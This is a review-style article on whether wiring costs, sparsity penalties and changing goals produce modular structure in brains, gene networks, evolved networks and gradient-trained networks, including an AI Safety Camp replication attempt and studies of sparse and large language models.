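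Low wiring cost also predicts the location of brain modules only approximately. *Constraints and spandrels of interareal connectomes* compared real modules in mouse and fly brains with those in artificial networks that had minimal wiring. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the agreement was 0.68 for the mouse and 0.62 for the fly. It was best for modules at the edges of the brain, such as the mouse's cerebellum, and worst for central ones that intertwine. *The modular organization of human anatomical brain networks* (Betzel, Medaglia and colleagues, 2017) looked only at connections that a rule for reducing cost would not predict. These connections also formed modules, which differed from those the standard method finds.

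In other biological networks, a connection is usually not a physical object, but Clune and colleagues suggest several ways it might still have a cost. Each additional regulator of a gene needs a binding site, which takes up limited space near the gene and lengthens the DNA that the cell has to copy. A protein has limited surface where other proteins can bind, and extra steps in a signalling pathway might slow its response. Clune and colleagues present these as hypotheses for future work, and no measurements yet show that such costs are large enough to shape gene networks.

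The sparseness of these networks does not show that connections are costly, because it has other possible causes. Espinosa-Soto notes that random mutations destroy interactions between genes more easily than they create them. *Estimating optimal sparseness of developmental gene networks using a semi-quantitative model* proposes that gene networks have the number of connections that makes them most robust. Too many connections would let disturbances spread, and too few could let a single mutation disable a gene. *On the contributions of topological features to transcriptional regulatory network robustness* also links robustness in *E. coli* and yeast to sparse connections among gene regulators.

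Ecological networks are also sparse, as *Explorability and the origin of network sparsity in living systems* points out. A food web does not reproduce, so selection cannot have favoured food webs with fewer connections. At least some sparseness in nature must therefore have another origin.

### Later tests

Other simulations have reproduced the main result. After reading a preprint of the 2013 paper, one independent group found that a connection cost also produced modules in evolved designs for computer chips. *Guiding Neuroevolution with Structural Objectives* (Ellefsen, Huizinga and Torresen, 2019) lists further studies in which costs improved performance on tasks with several subproblems or skills. But most of those studies share authors with the original paper, and they used tasks that suit modular networks.

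In *The Evolutionary Origins of Hierarchy* (2016), Mengistu, Huizinga, Mouret and Clune tested connection costs on logic problems in which small subproblems combine into larger ones. A cost again made networks more modular and faster to adapt. They then selected for networks with high accuracy, low connection costs and low modularity scores. These networks were no more modular than those evolved without a cost, but they solved more subproblems and still adapted faster.

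Modularity therefore cannot be the only reason networks with low connection costs adapt quickly. Mengistu and colleagues attribute the remaining advantage to hierarchy, meaning that small units combine into larger ones. Bernatskiy and Bongard (2018), in *Evolving morphology automatically reformulates the problem of designing modular control*, suggest a simpler explanation, that a network with fewer connections may give evolution fewer things to adjust. The retina networks that adapted in 3 generations instead of 65 were both more modular and sparser, so modularity may not fully explain their speed either.

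A preference for few connections can also do harm. In earlier work on simulated robots, Bernatskiy and Bongard found a combination of body and task that only a non-modular controller could handle. They also found that a stronger preference for sparse controllers made it much harder to evolve solutions to some control tasks.

Lower connection cost does not always bring more modularity, either. Dehghani (2026), in *Evolutionary Optimization Reveals Structural Constraints on Reservoir Architecture for Spatiotemporal Chaos*, evolved networks to predict a chaotic system. Connection cost fell steeply over the generations, while modularity settled within a narrow middle range. This is only an indirect test, because evolution adjusted five general settings, such as network size and the number of connections per node. The program then wired each network at random, so evolution could not alter single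 connections. The task also had no obvious separate parts, unlike the retina task, where a connection cost produced working modules.

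## Whether the results carry over to networks trained by gradient descent

Kashtan and Alon's work reached AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue their developers' intended goals, partly through John Wentworth. In his post *Evolution of Modularity*, he summarises a chapter of Alon's textbook and concludes that "modularity in the system evolves to match modularity in the environment". His examples are biological. Animals have separate digestive tracts and lungs, and their food can change without changing how they need to breathe. The ribosome, which makes a cell's proteins, does much the same job everywhere, and most of its pieces have no obvious function of their own. Wentworth had seen no quantitative evidence that natural environments change in the way the theory requires, and he makes no claim about gradient descent in the post.

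A team he mentored at the 2022 AI Safety Camp took the idea further. *Selection Theorems* (CallumMcDougall, 2022) describes the project as research into how to measure modularity and what selects for it in learned systems. The team wondered whether varying an agent's objective during training, while the skills it needed stayed the same, would give it a separate module for the objective. Developers might then find that module, freeze its weights and continue to train the rest of the agent. The team offered this as a way the research might matter, but highly doubted it would work. They also left open whether gradient descent by itself acts like a changing goal, since each step usually uses different examples.

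Lucius Bushnaq, a member of the team, was more confident in comments from around that time. He wrote that connection costs were "basically confirmed" as a significant cause of modularity, though he doubted that they were the only one. He also suggested that larger networks might be more modular because they have more interactions between weights to tune. The project continued after the camp, and its later posts covered how to define modularity and how sensitive a solution is to small changes in its weights.

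### The failed replication

The team first tried to reproduce Kashtan and Alon's result on the retina task. They used an evolutionary algorithm, so even a success would have been weak evidence about gradient descent. Their networks were not modular under either a fixed goal or alternating goals, and changing the mutation rate, the population size or the selection method made no difference. The replication was inexact because the team chose parents in a simpler way than Kashtan and Alon had and skipped the logic circuits, where the original effect was larger.

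They suggested that alternating between the same two goals rewards any network that handles that particular switch well, and that some non-modular networks may do so even better than modular ones. Modular networks would have the advantage on new goals, but the experiment included none. The team therefore proposed drawing each goal from a large set that shares the same subgoals, so that no goal comes up twice. They also acknowledged that their algorithm might have been unable to find the modular solutions.

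Clune and colleagues alternated between the same two goals on the same task, and modularity rose. So non-modular networks tuned to the switch can't be the whole explanation, unless evolution finds such networks only in some setups. The rate of switching might make the difference, since modularity rises only at certain rates.

In its review of the biological literature, the team also wrongly states that the best networks evolved for performance alone did better than the best ones evolved with a connection cost, and uses this to explain why selection for performance doesn't produce modules. The median network evolved with a cost classified every image correctly, so no network could have done better.

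### Does gradient descent favour networks that need fewer changes?

The team argued on theoretical grounds that a modular network can adapt to a new goal by changing one module, so the search has fewer weights to adjust. This makes sense when mutations alter a few connections at a time. Gradient descent adjusts all the weights at once, so it is less clear that needing fewer changes helps.

A small example shows why. In Friedlander and colleagues' model, AB = G, the matrices A and B can stand for the two layers of a network with no nonlinear functions. Suppose that G is the identity matrix, A is a rotation by an angle t, and B is the opposite rotation:

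A = [cos t −sin t; sin t cos t] and B = [cos t sin t; −sin t cos t]

The network solves the task at every angle t, but it is modular only when t is a multiple of a quarter turn. At other angles, each input affects both middle nodes, and the second layer undoes the mixing.

Weight decay, the usual penalty on squared weights, equals 4 at every angle, so it does not favor one rotation over another. It does penalize some other non-modular solutions more heavily, such as A = [1 1; 1 2] with its inverse, for which it equals 14. An L1 penalty, which is on the sum of absolute weights, is lowest for the modular solution.

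Suppose the goal changes to G = [2 0; 0 1], so the top-left entry of AB must rise from 1 to 2. The table compares the two starting points, using a step size of 0.1 and the squared error summed over all entries of AB − G.

| | Modular (t = 0) | Tangled (t = 45°) |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of squared weights | 4 | 4 |
| Sum of absolute weights | 4 | 5.66 |
| Fewest weights that must change | 1 | 2 |
| Top-left entry of AB after one step of gradient descent | 1.44 | 1.44 |
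| The same after one step of Adam | 1.21 | 1.30 |

Starting from the modular network, gradient descent raises one weight in each layer from 1 to 1.2. Starting from the tangled one, it changes two weights in each layer by about 0.14. AB changes in the same way in both networks, at this step and every later one, because rotating the middle layer turns one training run into the other. This holds for any sequence of goals, so switching goals gives the modular network no advantage here.

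This doesn't contradict Kashtan and colleagues' solvable model, in which evolution also followed the steepest slope. That model amounts to gradient descent with weight decay on a network without a middle layer. There, the two goals together determine every connection, whereas in a network with a middle layer they determine only the product AB.

Practical networks lack this symmetry because they apply a nonlinear function to each middle node separately, so rotating the middle layer changes what they compute. Adam, a popular variant of gradient descent, also scales the step for each weight separately. Its first step moves every weight with a non-zero slope by the same distance, which in this example helps the tangled network more. Losing the symmetry could therefore favour either kind of network, and only experiments can show which.

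Ordinary training also has no population. When goals switch, evolution replaces lineages that adapt slowly with ones that adapt quickly, but a single network has no competitors to replace it if it adapts slowly.

### Experiments with changing goals

The most direct test is a small experiment that a reader of the team's posts described in a comment. The reader trained networks on pairs of handwritten digits, x and y. Some networks always had to output x + y. Others had to output ax + by, where a and b varied during training and were both 1 for the last 10 of 100 passes through the data. The reader then swapped one digit for another and measured how much the network's internal activity changed relative to its size. The activity should change less in a network that handles the digits separately.

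The average change was 0.68 with the fixed goal and 0.55 with varying goals, over about four runs of each. Training with varying goals also failed completely once or twice. The theory predicts a difference in this direction, but the measure would also fall if a network responded less strongly to both digits. The reader was not satisfied with the measure.

*Flexible task abstractions emerge in linear networks with fast and bounded units* (Sandbrink, 2024) describes a network with gates that control how much each part contributes. Gradient descent trained both the weights and the gates while the task kept switching. The network formed internal components for the different tasks, switched between them faster as training went on, and could combine them for new tasks. This required the gates to learn faster than the weights and to stay within fixed limits, with no negative values. Changing goals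 did produce reusable parts here, but in a network whose design already allowed parts to be selected.

### Experiments with connection costs

Researchers tried connection costs on gradient-trained networks long before Clune and colleagues used them on evolved networks. In *Simulating the Evolution of Modular Neural Systems* (2001), Bullinaria notes that standard gradient descent tends to spread each task across the whole middle layer. He cites a 1992 study by Jacobs and Jordan as showing that a simple bias towards short connections can lead to modular networks.

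In Bullinaria's simulations, networks learned by gradient descent to identify a pattern and its position, while evolution decided which middle nodes served which task. Separate modules evolved when the networks had 18 middle nodes and were trained on squared error. With cross-entropy, the standard measure for classification, the populations became completely non-modular and learned better. When he doubled the number of nodes, the results with squared error varied from run to run. So whether modules help gradient descent can depend on the error measure.

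#### Which penalties produce modules

Weight decay is the most common penalty on connections, but it doesn't seem to produce modules, even in nonlinear networks. Qian, Liang and Fiete (2025), in *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation*, trained networks with three hidden layers to compute four separate functions, each of a single input. Networks trained with weight decay still mixed the four computations. In a simpler linear network, an L1 penalty made the connections sparse but not modular.

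Random noise worked better, splitting the wiring into four modules when Qian and colleagues added it to each node in proportion to the node's activity. Noise of a constant size, which is mathematically equivalent to weight decay, did not have this effect. Mixing streams that must later be separated gives noise more chances to corrupt the answer, so keeping them apart reduces error. Dropout, a common training method that switches off nodes at random, also made the networks more modular. However, the training data needed for modules to appear grew exponentially with the number of separate functions, which could be a serious obstacle for complicated tasks.

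The closest counterpart to Clune and colleagues' experiment is in *Seeing is Believing* (Liu, Gan and Tegmark, 2023). Liu and colleagues gave each node a position and penalised the absolute value of each weight multiplied by the length of its connection. Every so often, their program also swapped nodes within a layer if this shortened the wiring. One network had to compute two formulas, one using inputs 1 and 3 and the other using inputs 2 and 4. It split into two parts with no connections between them.

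L1 alone again gave a sparse network without modules. The swaps mattered because gradient descent could get stuck with long connections that no small change in the weights would remove. This problem is less severe for an evolutionary algorithm that adds and deletes whole connections.

Accuracy usually fell only slightly, as on handwritten digits, where it went from 98.5% to 98.0%, but on one formula the error rose about elevenfold. Liu and colleagues mostly identified modules by looking at diagrams of the networks, and the modules did not always match subtasks. A network that learned addition modulo 59 developed three parallel modules whose outputs seemed to count as votes on the answer. Removing any one of them cut accuracy from 100% to between 15% and 34%.

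Length costs have also affected other kinds of network. *Geometric constraints and cognitive inputs jointly shape emergent brain dynamics and topology* places the nodes of recurrent networks, in which signals can loop back, at the positions of brain regions. It reports that the networks developed stable, brain-like wiring during training, before they could predict activity in real brains.

*Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules* (2025) comes closest to what the Safety Camp team hoped for. It applied a connection cost to agents trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards). As the cost increased, the agents developed one module for horizontal movement and another for vertical. At still higher costs, their performance collapsed. The two modules divide up the agent's skills, and neither is a separate place where the agent's goal is stored.

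#### Specialised parts without separate wiring

Shi, Ouyang and Qian (2026) obtained a more favourable result for L1 in *Sparsity-driven emergence of functional modularity in multitask neural networks*. They trained one network to do five calculations at once, such as a + b and a², then removed weights one at a time to see which calculations each one affected. Their specialisation score is higher when each important weight matters for fewer calculations. In the deepest of the three blocks of weights they scored, this score was 0.28 without a penalty and 0.88 with a fairly strong L1 penalty. Weight decay produced much less specialisation, and the calculations still largely shared the weights in the first block in every case.

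The L1 results probably differ because Shi and colleagues measured what weights do, while Qian and colleagues measured how the network is wired. Each calculation also had its own outputs, which makes it easier for the last layers to specialise.

A network can also have structural modules that don't specialize in different functions. In *Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization*, Béna and Goodman (2021) built networks from two groups of 100 nodes and controlled how many connections ran between them. Each group received one handwritten digit. The network had to output one of the digits if both were odd or both even, and the other digit if not, so the groups only needed to exchange whether their digits were odd or even.

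By two of three measures, the groups began to specialise in their own digits only when Q exceeded 0.49, out of a maximum of 0.5, which meant keeping fewer than 1% of the possible connections between them. At a Q of 0.35, with about 18% of those connections, there was little or no specialisation. A moderately high Q in a trained network is therefore poor evidence that its modules do different jobs. A later version of the paper, *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints* (Béna and Goodman, 2025), adds that specialisation appeared only when the features of the environment were meaningfully separable.

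#### Sparse language models

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) tested an extreme limit on connections in small language models. They trained the models on Python code and, after every training step, set all but the largest weights to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 remained. For each of 20 simple tasks, they looked for the smallest part of the model that could do the task alone. These parts were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with the same overall error. One of them, which chooses the right quotation mark to close a piece of text, had 12 nodes and nine connections.

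*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) found that many of the remaining individual weights also have an understandable role, unlike weights in ordinary models. Limiting connections makes these models easier to analyze. But Gao and colleagues measured the size of the parts rather than modularity, and small parts for different tasks could still overlap or connect densely to one another. Sparser models also performed worse at a given size, and the method was hard to scale beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights.

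### Are ordinary networks already modular?

The Safety Camp team thought that modern networks might already be modular without any special pressure, partly because of studies by Daniel Filan and colleagues that looked for clusters in trained networks. According to the team, Filan later reported that a different measure showed no more modularity than expected by chance. The team's own measures could also give conflicting results about whether the same network was modular.

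A task with separate parts doesn't guarantee specialisation. In *Emergence of functionally differentiated structures via mutual information minimization*, recurrent networks had to remember two independent signals. Their nodes responded to mixtures of both unless training included a penalty on the information the two halves of the network shared.

Large language models show clearer specialisation. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (Han, Andreas and colleagues, 2026) examined six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters on 46 tasks in four areas: language, formal reasoning, social reasoning and physical reasoning. For each task, it identified the 0.1% of neurons that mattered most. Two tasks from the same area shared 12.9% of these neurons on average, and two from different areas shared 3.0%. Disrupting the neurons for one task reduced accuracy by 25.9 percentage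 points on other tasks in the same area and by 2.5 points on tasks from other areas. The effect was weakest for social reasoning, where accuracy fell by 7.9 points within the area and 2.0 points outside it.

Training doesn't penalise these models for active neurons, so Han and colleagues conclude that specialisation doesn't require the energy constraints that brains face. They suggest that it prevents different kinds of reasoning from interfering with one another. This suggestion resembles Espinosa-Soto and Wagner's theory more than either of the two main explanations, but Han and colleagues studied finished models, so they couldn't test what caused the specialisation. They also didn't establish whether the wiring is modular. The neurons for all four areas were concentrated in the same layers, and the study didn't measure how densely these neurons connect to each other.

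Some of the overlap between related tasks may come from their similar inputs rather than from learning. Li and Li (2026), in *Pre-carved Niches*, applied a similar method to a model with 410 million parameters at every step of its early training. Before training, when the weights were still random, two grammar tasks already shared 15.3% of their most important neurons, against a baseline of 4.2%.

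Training then increased the overlap between these tasks to more than 50% within about 80 steps. Physical reasoning tasks, which the model had not yet begun to learn, showed almost no extra overlap with one another. Similarly, Han and colleagues found that the neurons of GPT-2, an older model that could not do their reasoning tasks, separated language from everything else but did not separate the three kinds of reasoning.
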